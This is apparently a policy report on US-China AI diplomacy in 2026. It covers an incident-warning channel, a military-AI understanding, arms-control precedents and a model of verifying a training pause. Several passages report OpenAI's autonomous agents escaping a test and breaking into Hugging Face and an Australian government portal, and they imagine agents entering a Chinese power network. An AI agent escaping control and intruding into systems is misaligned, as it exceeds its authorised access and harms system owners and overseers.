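Incident reports describe an event instead of a capability, so they don't require standing access to a laboratory. The victim usually has its own evidence that something happened, and the reporting state decides how much to add. Intent is difficult to establish because an accidental intrusion and a deliberate one can look the same to the victim.

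### Five candidate subjects

The ranking below applies the first three questions to five subjects that officials and analysts have proposed.

| Rank | Subject | Shared harm | Ease of checking | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident warnings | High | Medium | Few to moderate |
| 2 | Misuse by non-state groups | High | Medium | Moderate, mainly intelligence sources |
| 3 | Testing practice | Medium | Medium | Moderate, since tests can teach attackers |
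| 4 | Human control of nuclear use | Very high | Very low | None for a pledge, a great many for inspection |
| 5 | Limits on training | Disputed | Low to medium | Many |

Incident warnings are the strongest candidate for agreement because both countries could stumble into a conflict that neither wanted, and because a warning can be short. Misuse by criminals or terrorists is the next strongest. A group that used AI to build a biological weapon would threaten both countries, and neither has a reason to protect it. But a useful warning may reveal how an intelligence agency found the group. A broader agreement on misuse would also have to deal with open-weight models, which Chinese companies rely on to win users abroad. The two countries can agree on a narrow promise to share warnings even if they fail to reach that broader agreement.

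Officials could exchange general testing methods without giving up much, but detailed hacking tests are much more sensitive. Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a bigger step than comparing tests because it could lead to obligations for companies.

Losing human control of nuclear weapons would harm both sides most, but an agreement to keep that control would be almost impossible to check because no nuclear power will let a rival study how it decides to launch. Limits on AI training come last because the two sides may not agree that they share the harm. A government that expects to win a race to superintelligence may see a slower race as a loss.

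### The diplomatic record, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have discussed all of these areas except, as far as public accounts show, limits on training.

| Date | Meeting | Main subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | AI risks in general | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Nuclear weapons | Both affirmed human control of the decision to use them |
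| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | An official AI dialogue | Discussed but not formalised |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators, then Trump and Xi, in the United States | AI risks and incidents | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Military decisions | A spoken understanding, according to the US Treasury secretary |
| 27 November 2026 (planned) | Next round of the AI dialogue | Testing, human judgement and incidents | Unconfirmed |

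The ranking fails its first test because it puts human control of nuclear use fourth, yet this was the first subject on which Biden and Xi agreed. It was ranked low because nobody can check compliance, but checking matters only to the extent that a state could gain by cheating. Neither president wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither revealed anything by saying so. The method therefore needs a fifth question about what a government would gain by breaking its promise.

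The risks that unequal leaders can agree to manage can change. A state that came to fear for the survival of its nuclear forces might want to automate its retaliation, and its rival would have no way to find out whether it had. The Lima pledge usefully records what both governments wanted in 2024, but it would provide little reassurance in that situation.

Trump and Xi were considering a regular dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but they did not formalise it. Two months later, 700 autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Such incidents made calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards more urgent. But talks became harder after three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, on 8 September of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits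 Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

The first AI dialogue still took place that month, during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two delegations. On 20 September Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

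Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described nearly the same results. It called the technology "super intelligence" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua continued to write "AI".

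Placing the dialogue inside the trade consultations has advantages, because Bessent and He already meet often and each has direct access to his president. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce expires in January. Chinese negotiators are also discussing shared risks with Bessent's department, the Treasury, which helped to tighten the chip controls. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule that restricts Chinese use of American chips abroad.

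ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to accelerate work on military crisis communications. It is unclear whether officials would use the AI channel or a military one if an AI system on a warship or drone caused an accident. They would have to settle that beforehand, because two officials who each expect the other to call may both stay silent.

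### The Shenzhen understanding

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a new agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described it in two ways in the same television interview. One version was that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and the other was that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

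The difference between the two versions is large. The underwater drones in the proposed defence of Taiwan could choose which ship to attack after losing contact with their operators. They would satisfy the second version because a commander would have approved the operation, but they might break the first because no person would approve each attack. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the US government has not explained whether approving a whole operation is enough.

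China's account is more cautious. According to Global Times (2026), China says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement Bessent described. The evidence supports, at most, a shared general position and an American description of something more specific.

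A clearer text would still be hard to enforce. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in the VOA report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it, and outsiders could not see how long the officer took. Unlike a pledge on nuclear use, a pledge on ordinary military operations is also one a state could gain by breaking, because a force that does not wait for human approval can react faster.

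That combination makes a pledge on military decisions less promising than the similar nuclear pledge. A better start would be a narrow rule, such as requiring a person's approval before a weapon fires near a rival's ships or aircraft in peacetime. Both sides would notice a violation, and neither would have to show the other its software.

### Did the November round take place?

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November, and that officials were preparing the agenda online and in person. On 24 November, Abiri's article in Caixin still described the meeting as due. As of 5 December, neither the meeting nor any outcome has been confirmed.

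The planned agenda fits the upper part of the ranking. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the round was postponed, the next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times. An exchange of testing methods would be easy to announce there, but a written definition of an AI incident would be a better sign of progress.

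### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Under the proposal, each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The public statements do not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also do not define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

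The OpenAI cases of 2026 offer a test of the channel. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face and broke into several other websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not an attack.

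Suppose several hundred American AI agents escape from a test and enter a Chinese power company's network. The company's engineers see a fast, coordinated intrusion from American servers, and they can't tell from their records that no one ordered it. The channel would have to work through five steps.

The first task is to decide whether the event counts. A rule based on damage might exclude agents that only looked around, although those most resemble spies. A rule based on the victim's nationality would have other gaps. Hugging Face is an American company, so an American intrusion there might not require a call to Beijing. But Chinese developers distribute their models through the site, and if the agents had altered the model files, the harm could have spread to users in China.

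Next, someone has to tell the government, because the channel connects governments and OpenAI would probably know about an escape before any official did. The Straits Times identifies the lack of a role for private companies as a weakness. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escape that a laboratory has not noticed or has decided to investigate quietly first. The channel therefore depends on a domestic rule that requires laboratories to report by a deadline, and the United States has no general rule of that kind.

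A warning call helps only if someone answers it. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A Chinese official who receives a call about an intrusion may want instructions from above before saying anything, and software agents could do a great deal of harm during the wait. Named officials on duty at all hours, with permission to receive a warning without commenting on it, would reduce the delay.

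The fourth step is to make the warning believable, which again raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Full records of the test would be good evidence of an accident, but they would also show Beijing what the model can do and which software flaws it used. China may not want to confirm which of its systems the agents entered. It would be safer to tell China when the agents escaped, which addresses they are using and when the developer will shut them down. Chinese engineers could then block the addresses and check for themselves whether the activity stopped on time.

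Such a message would limit the damage and give Chinese leaders a reason to wait an hour before responding. It would not prove innocence, since an attacker could also call off a deliberate attack and describe it as an accident. Repeated "accidents" at valuable targets would soon destroy the credibility of such messages.

The last step comes after the incident, and the public terms include no duty to explain the cause, repair the harm or prevent a repetition. Without such a duty, the channel would help in the first hours, but both governments would then be left to draw their own conclusions.

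Open-weight models also complicate the proposal, because it refers to each side's own models. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, has a product built on a Chinese model. If an agent based on that product broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might expect a warning from Washington, since an American company had deployed the agent. Washington might reply that the model was Chinese. A duty to warn based on who operates the agent would avoid this argument and be easier to apply, because the operator is the one who can switch it off.

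The channel also links only two countries, while agents can go anywhere. It would not have covered the Australian portal at all. A third country could be the first to detect an escape that later reached China, but it would not be part of the arrangement.

The channel is still a reasonable choice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University points out that the two countries need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not trust each other's strategy. He recommends designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, all of which would take few resources and reveal little. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also thinks the channel would be easy to set up, but doubts that governments will use it effectively. A practice alert about an invented incident every few months would provide some evidence of whether they will before a real one occurs.

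### How a lead affects the willingness to talk

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the American lead makes talks easier. Trump is confident that the United States is ahead in AI, and Chan says this "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. A president who thought China was about to overtake the United States would find it harder to defend meetings about shared safety. Chan also thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

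The same confidence can work against an agreement. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. These statements are easier to reconcile if talks and limits are separate choices. The leading country can hold talks or set up a warning system while giving up almost nothing, but a limit on training would reduce its lead.

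Daley adds that a leader's willingness to agree to mutual warning of large training runs depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. If it thinks a rival could catch up within months, the warnings protect it too, but if it expects a short lead to become permanent, they only help the rival react, and the leader will refuse. American confidence therefore helps talks only up to a point. A White House that was sure of reaching superintelligence first, and of what it would gain, would have little reason to be open about its progress.

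Followers have their own reasons to refuse limits. China says it takes AI safety seriously, but it has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up. Its position on nuclear weapons is similar. In Shenzhen the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date, but announced no talks on cutting their arsenals. China has consistently rejected three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Beijing would probably see a cap on training runs the same way, as a rule that preserved the American lead. Xi prefers the principle that AI must stay under human control, which would not slow China's developers.

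George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, says China sees the "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem in the AI competition. After Shenzhen, for example, Bessent presented the military understanding as unrelated to competition, then called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to discuss safety while keeping China behind. Chen still expects cooperation on a few subjects of common interest.

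It is difficult to test whether confidence made the Americans willing to talk. The US proposed an incident channel after the July intrusion at Hugging Face, so alarm may explain the proposal equally well. The proposal also came when one widely reported benchmark showed Chinese models catching up, though Trump may not have followed the benchmarks. If Chan is right, American interest in the dialogue should fall when a Chinese laboratory releases a model that clearly matches the best American one. If fear of accidents matters more, interest should rise after the next escape, whoever is ahead.

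China's leads have had less effect on the talks so far, because the agenda mostly concerns models and software agents. Robots and drones appear only in Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding, and Beijing has not repeated that description. Leaving them out suits China, because rules on autonomous weapons would affect an industry where it is strong, and factory visits would reveal its production capacity. The United States may also be content to leave them out while it builds hundreds of thousands of attack drones.

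## How to balance concessions that are not alike

As long as the talks avoid limits, neither government has to decide what it would give up. An equal limit on computing capacity, for example, could require much more of the United States than of China. In April 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. If each agreed to keep no more than 25% of that total, the United States would have to shut down two-thirds of its capacity, while China could expand its own by two-thirds.

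Some limits have no counterpart on the other side. China could promise never to cut off rare earth exports, but the United States refines too little for the same promise to be worth anything. It would have to offer a different concession, and the two governments would have to agree on how much would be a fair exchange.

How much a concession is worth depends on whether negotiators compare the deal with what each side has today or with what each would have in a few years without it. An early critic of the 1972 nuclear arms agreement complained that its defenders used only the second comparison (republished in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). A deal on chips would raise the same problem. Forecasts of China's output in 2027 range from 1.2 million AI chips to more than 6 million, and an American who believes the low figure will think an offer of a million Nvidia chips is far too generous.

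### Four forms of balance

| Form | What happens to existing leads | Precedent | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings | The leader gives up more | US-Soviet understanding at Vladivostok, 1974 | The same maximum size of training run for both |
| Agreed ratio | The agreement fixes a gap | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A set share of compute for each country |
| Exchange across layers | One lead pays for another | US-China deal of June 2025 and, informally, SALT I in 1972 | Chips for monitored training or minerals |
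| Rules of conduct | Nothing | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | A duty to warn when AI agents escape |

An agreed ratio of American to Chinese compute doesn't have to match the present gap. Fixing it at the 2025 ratio of five to one would make China's lag permanent, so Beijing would have little reason to accept. A ratio of five to three would let China triple its 2025 compute, and Washington would probably refuse that.

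### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) stopped most of that building and capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, the largest warships of the time. The United States and Britain were allowed 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in a ratio of 5:5:3, and the same ratio applied to their aircraft carriers.

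Japan found the terms hardest to accept. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Japanese navy thought it needed at least 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The treaty allowed it 60% of the American total. As compensation, the chief Japanese delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, obtained a ban on new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet sent against Japan would therefore have to fight far from a well-equipped port.

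If the lack of bases kept 75,000 tons of American ships out of the fighting, about 14% of the total, Japan's 315,000 tons would be 70% of the remaining 450,000, the ratio its navy wanted. But the navy's 70% already assumed a war close to home, so the ban would have had to cause that loss on top of the usual difficulties of distance. Kato also had reasons for accepting the treaty that were unrelated to bases. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Washington, and that he saw the treaty would shrink the American fleet too.

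Britain gave up an existing lead in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The Japanese delegation put the ratio of British, American and Japanese naval strength before the treaty at 147 to 100 to 70.5. British leaders accepted equality with the United States because they expected to come third if the naval race continued. Britain also remained free to build any number of cruisers, which protected the empire's sea routes. The United States got a fleet clearly larger than Japan's and an end to a race that American voters disliked.

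The gap in the treaty soon led the three navies to compete in cruisers, and they had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930. Japanese officers who had never accepted the ratio challenged it in 1930. In 1936, with the original treaty about to expire, the United States, Britain and France signed a new *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* without Japan.

Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the 1922 treaty only confirmed cuts that the governments already wanted. In 1919, for example, Britain had told its armed forces to assume in their budgets that there would be no major war for ten years. Costlow's point helps explain why the bargain failed once Japanese politics changed. But the three governments' wish to save money didn't settle whether Japan should have 60% or 70%. The ban on island bases helped settle that by addressing the reason Japan wanted the higher number.

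### SALT I and the missing limit on warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One was a permanent treaty limiting missile defences. The other was a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers that openly allowed the two sides unequal numbers. The launcher figures below come from FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
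|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without retiring older missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Missile warheads, by White House figures of June 1972 | About 5,900 | About 3,700 |
| Heavy bombers, outside the agreement | About 450 | About 190 |

The United States led in warheads because of MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The agreement did not limit MIRVs, so the exchange was only informal. Washington accepted fewer launchers because it expected to keep its lead in MIRVs.

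The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out what the White House thought it had gained. The United States could not add many launchers before 1978, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. The freeze interrupted the Soviet programme but did not restrict American work on MIRVs. Moscow kept its higher number of launchers. It also got a lasting limit on missile defences, which it had tried to make the only subject of the talks after early attempts at a comprehensive agreement failed.

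The American advantage was short-lived. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016). At that rate, it could have closed the 1972 gap of 2,200 warheads in less than five years if the Americans had added none. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned colleagues in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would shift the arms race toward that weapon.

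The two governments had discussed a ban on MIRVs, but each proposed the version that suited it. The Americans, who began testing MIRVs in 1968, wanted to ban tests and deployment, with on-site inspections. That would have left the United States with a tested design and the Soviet Union without one. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment without such inspections, which would have let them keep testing while the Americans gave up their lead. *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) recounts that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled Kissinger joking that it was clever of Moscow to suggest banning something only the Americans had. By 1979 Kissinger thought both countries would have been better off without MIRVs.

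The unequal launcher numbers were also hard to defend in Washington. One White House official predicted in 1972 that only the most sophisticated 5% of Americans would accept the argument that the Soviets had an active building programme and the United States did not. That September the Senate voted 56 to 35 for an amendment asking the president not to accept levels below the Soviet Union's in any future treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009).

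Kissinger still tried to make the exchange explicit. In March 1974 he proposed that the Soviets keep more missiles in total and the Americans more missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to allow the United States 1,100 missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union 1,000. Kissinger wanted a much larger difference, and Brezhnev replied that accepting it would destroy him politically, according to Time's *The Detente Dilemma*. At home, the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, dismissed the trade because he thought a lead in MIRVs was worth little unless the missiles were accurate and could carry heavy loads, according to the US Department of Defense's official history.

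The two sides turned to equal ceilings instead. At Vladivostok in November 1974 they settled on 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. Equal numbers were easier to defend in the Senate, but they did not end the argument about fairness. When the two countries signed a full treaty with equal ceilings in 1979, a critic in the television debate *The United States and SALT* (1979) objected that the treaty only appeared equal.

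A deal on AI could fail the way SALT I did. Suppose Washington accepted a generous limit on Chinese chips because it was confident that American algorithms were better. Chinese developers might copy or match the algorithms within a few years, and China would still have the chips.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two countries signed at the same summit as SALT I, regulated this behaviour but did not limit the size of either navy. Ships had to keep a safe distance when watching the other side, stay out of its formations and use international signals. The agreement also banned mock attacks and required a few days' notice of dangerous exercises. Officers would report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them, according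 to FAS.

The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement was quick to negotiate because both sides benefited from fewer accidents and neither had to reveal or give up a weapon. Naval staffs finished the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. SALT I, by comparison, took two and a half years.

The annual meeting preserved the agreement in bad times. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight Soviet violations around one ship, the USS *Harlan County*. The Navy's chief considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that a delay might let Moscow claim the United States had broken the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish social programme, and their hosts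 kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Winkler (2022) tells this story in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* and adds that both navies changed some of their practices after such meetings.

John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement may not have caused the decline, but other governments evidently found it useful, because eleven more NATO members signed similar ones with Moscow.

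Rules of conduct work best when both sides run the same risks. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against a US-China version of the US-Soviet agreement, partly because the Soviet navy operated across the world's oceans, while China has acted aggressively in nearby seas. Risks from AI agents aren't evenly shared either. The escapes of 2026 that prompted the US-China incident channel came from an American laboratory, so a duty to warn would at first fall mainly on the United States. The American government proposed the channel anyway, which suggests it considered the burden small.

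### Chips for monitored training

An exchange across layers must specify what each side provides and when. Suppose the United States licenses 10,000 advanced chips a month for a year, all for named Chinese data centres. In return, China declares every large training run in those centres and lets foreign monitors check each run's size.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gives | 120,000 chips over the year | Access for monitors |
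| Gains | Knowledge of some large training runs, and export revenue | Compute that its own factories cannot yet supply |
| Loses | Part of its lead in compute | Some secrecy, and some customers for its own chipmakers |
| Could cheat by | Delaying licences, or using what monitors learn to plan sabotage | Training elsewhere without declaring it |
| Can take back | Chips not yet delivered | Future access, but not what monitors have learned |

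Neither side can fully reverse its concession, since installed chips keep working and monitors remember what they saw. Making the concessions in small steps reduces the danger. If China cheated from the start and the United States took three months to notice, China would have received 30,000 chips instead of 120,000. China could also start by showing monitors only the total computing used, and add detail as deliveries continued.

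The bigger problem is that one chip can replace another. China could move its ordinary AI work into the monitored data centres and use the freed chips elsewhere to train the models it most wanted to hide. The United States would then be making its concession in return for information about the least interesting Chinese projects. To prevent this, monitoring would have to cover all large Chinese data centres, whoever made their chips. Beijing would almost certainly ask for the same access in the United States, which would turn the modest trade into a general agreement on training.

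China may not want the chips enough to give up secrecy for them, since it turned away most of the H200s it was offered. It might give up more for Nvidia's newest chips, but selling those would also reduce the American lead more. Fudan University analysts see the current American policy of selective approval as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of computing power. China will offer less for the chips if it expects the supply to stop.

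Trading chips for secure supplies of rare earths would not require inspections, but if the deal broke down, losing rare-earth magnets would hurt the United States much sooner than losing new chips would hurt China. China could correct this imbalance by filling an American stockpile before the chips arrived. Each country would then hold goods that the other could not take back. Such a deal might calm the trade dispute, but it would not directly reduce the risks of AI.

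The two governments have already made one exchange of this kind, the June 2025 deal over H20 chips and rare earths. Both sides were mostly trading away restrictions they had imposed only weeks earlier, so the deal restored earlier trade without limiting either side's underlying lead. It is therefore weak evidence that they could trade a lasting limit on one lead for a limit on another.

### Should trade and safety be linked?

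Kissinger is the best-known advocate of linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on another. He feared that arms control without restraint elsewhere would make Soviet expansion easier, because every aggressive act would bring new appeals to protect the talks. *The Decade of Détente*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that he also made help in ending the Vietnam War something of a condition for progress on trade and arms. Linkage is also attractive for unequal leaders in AI because a country with nothing to offer at one layer can make a concession at another.

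Americans and Chinese who link AI governance to export controls often want opposite changes to those controls. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for both slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. At a conference two months earlier, Xi called for more global guidance of AI and criticized American limits on sharing technology, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

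MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep trade out of the talks. They reject offering China better chips in return for limits on its open-weight models, because Beijing would see the request as an attempt to hold back its industry. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls parallel action, in which technical experts compare tests and safeguards and each country adopts whatever it finds useful without waiting for the other. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each president already wanted a human to control the decision to use the weapons, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to say so publicly.

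Parallel action suits subjects where each side gains from acting alone. The United States may lead in safety tests for now, while China has four years' experience of running detailed AI rules, so each can learn from the other (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Talks can also provide intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said talks show where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable. Remarks like that could make Chinese experts less willing to speak freely.

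But parallel action cannot produce a limit that each country would accept only if the other did too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, takes a middle position. He wants the dialogue to exclude export controls but aim for some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

Linking export controls to other bargains can weaken trust in later controls, even when the bargain succeeds. CSIS argues that after the United States traded away controls it had called essential to national security, allies had reason to doubt the purpose of later ones. CSIS proposes that Washington and Beijing negotiate rules for using export controls, such as procedures for adding a product, removing a company from a list or checking a buyer. This would apply the approach of the Incidents at Sea Agreement to trade, with each side keeping its controls but using them more predictably.

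The case for separate talks is stronger for now. Incident warnings and shared tests don't require concessions on chips, and tying them to such concessions would expose them to every trade dispute. Linking the talks makes more sense for limits on training, where the United States would give up a lot and China would have to offer something substantial in return.

### Does China want limits because it is behind?

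In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) believe that China favours AI arms control because it trails in models and hardware and so gains if everyone else slows down. The second reason, in their view, is that China intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They would have the United States deny China chips, software and cloud access instead of agreeing to arms control.

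An equal ceiling does help the follower, but other kinds of limit do not. A fixed ratio would protect the American lead in compute, just as a ban on testing MIRVs would have protected the American lead in 1970. A follower's selfish motive for wanting a limit is also a poor guide to whether the limit is wise, since Kissinger came to regret the MIRV race that a ban might have prevented.

Their evidence on cheating is historical, mainly German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. It is a good reason to reject limits on training without strong verification, which they think is almost impossible for AI. It matters less for a warning channel, where a country that breaks its promise gains little. Their own policy is also hard to enforce. They describe Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services and an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia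 servers through Singapore.

Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported, tested the claim that China wants limits. A pause at the frontier would have held back American laboratories first, and Chinese developers a few months behind could have used the time to catch up. Yet on 14 September, two days after Amodei spoke, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow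 Frontier Research*, 2026).

These refusals are hard to reconcile with the idea that China wants any limit it can get, but they do not rule out that it wants limits that bind only the United States. A China Daily article from February 2026 fits that narrower claim better. It said it would be better to "slow down a bit" for safety, and that countries with advanced AI had the greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence.

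The test is also imperfect because Amodei's proposal came with tighter chip controls, and Beijing may have rejected those rather than the slowdown. Trump also rejected the slowdown and called fears about AI a hoax, so there was little American restraint for China to exploit. A better test would be an offer to slow the largest training runs in both countries, with inspections and no new chip controls. If Beijing accepted the slowdown but refused the inspections, the suspicion of cheating would be much easier to believe, although fear of espionage could also explain the refusal.

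## How to keep an agreement stable while the leads change

Suppose both governments agreed to slow down and paused their largest training runs. The gap between their best models would stop changing, but both countries would keep building data centres, so each could do more with a secret training run in the second year than in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of such a pause to calculate how quickly the time available to catch a cheat shrinks.

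### How fast a follower catches a paused leader

Gan gives a leader and a follower one number each for AI capability. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, δ:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

If the follower's own research adds a constant amount a each month, and the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

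For example, suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower advances 16.7 points a month, fast enough to close the gap in six months. But once half the gap is closed, diffusion contributes only half as much and the follower's speed falls to about 10 points a month, so catching up takes 12 months. A leader with a six-month lead could therefore stop on its own for nearly a year before losing it.

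Gan's full model lets research speed up as AI improves, but uses the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. In the model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during a mutual pause. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only every 12 months. A follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's paused models. If it began a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader's response window shrinks by the same amount, although the visible gap has not changed. A rule that inspectors must find violations within ten months would be good enough at the start, but a year later the follower could catch up before that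 deadline.

### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan assigns each country the following payoffs. They are the same for the leader and the follower.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, and the cost of development. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control is worth 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and advancing costs 0.8. If both countries pause, they share control equally, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

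Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0. Monitoring changes this by giving the victim a chance to restart its own programme in time. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if a country cheated, and w the response window in months. The cheat then escapes detection within the window with probability e^(−mw). It gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if its rival catches it and restarts. Pausing is at least as good as cheating when

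2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, where 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. If the window is 12 months, deterring cheating requires at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032, findings a month.

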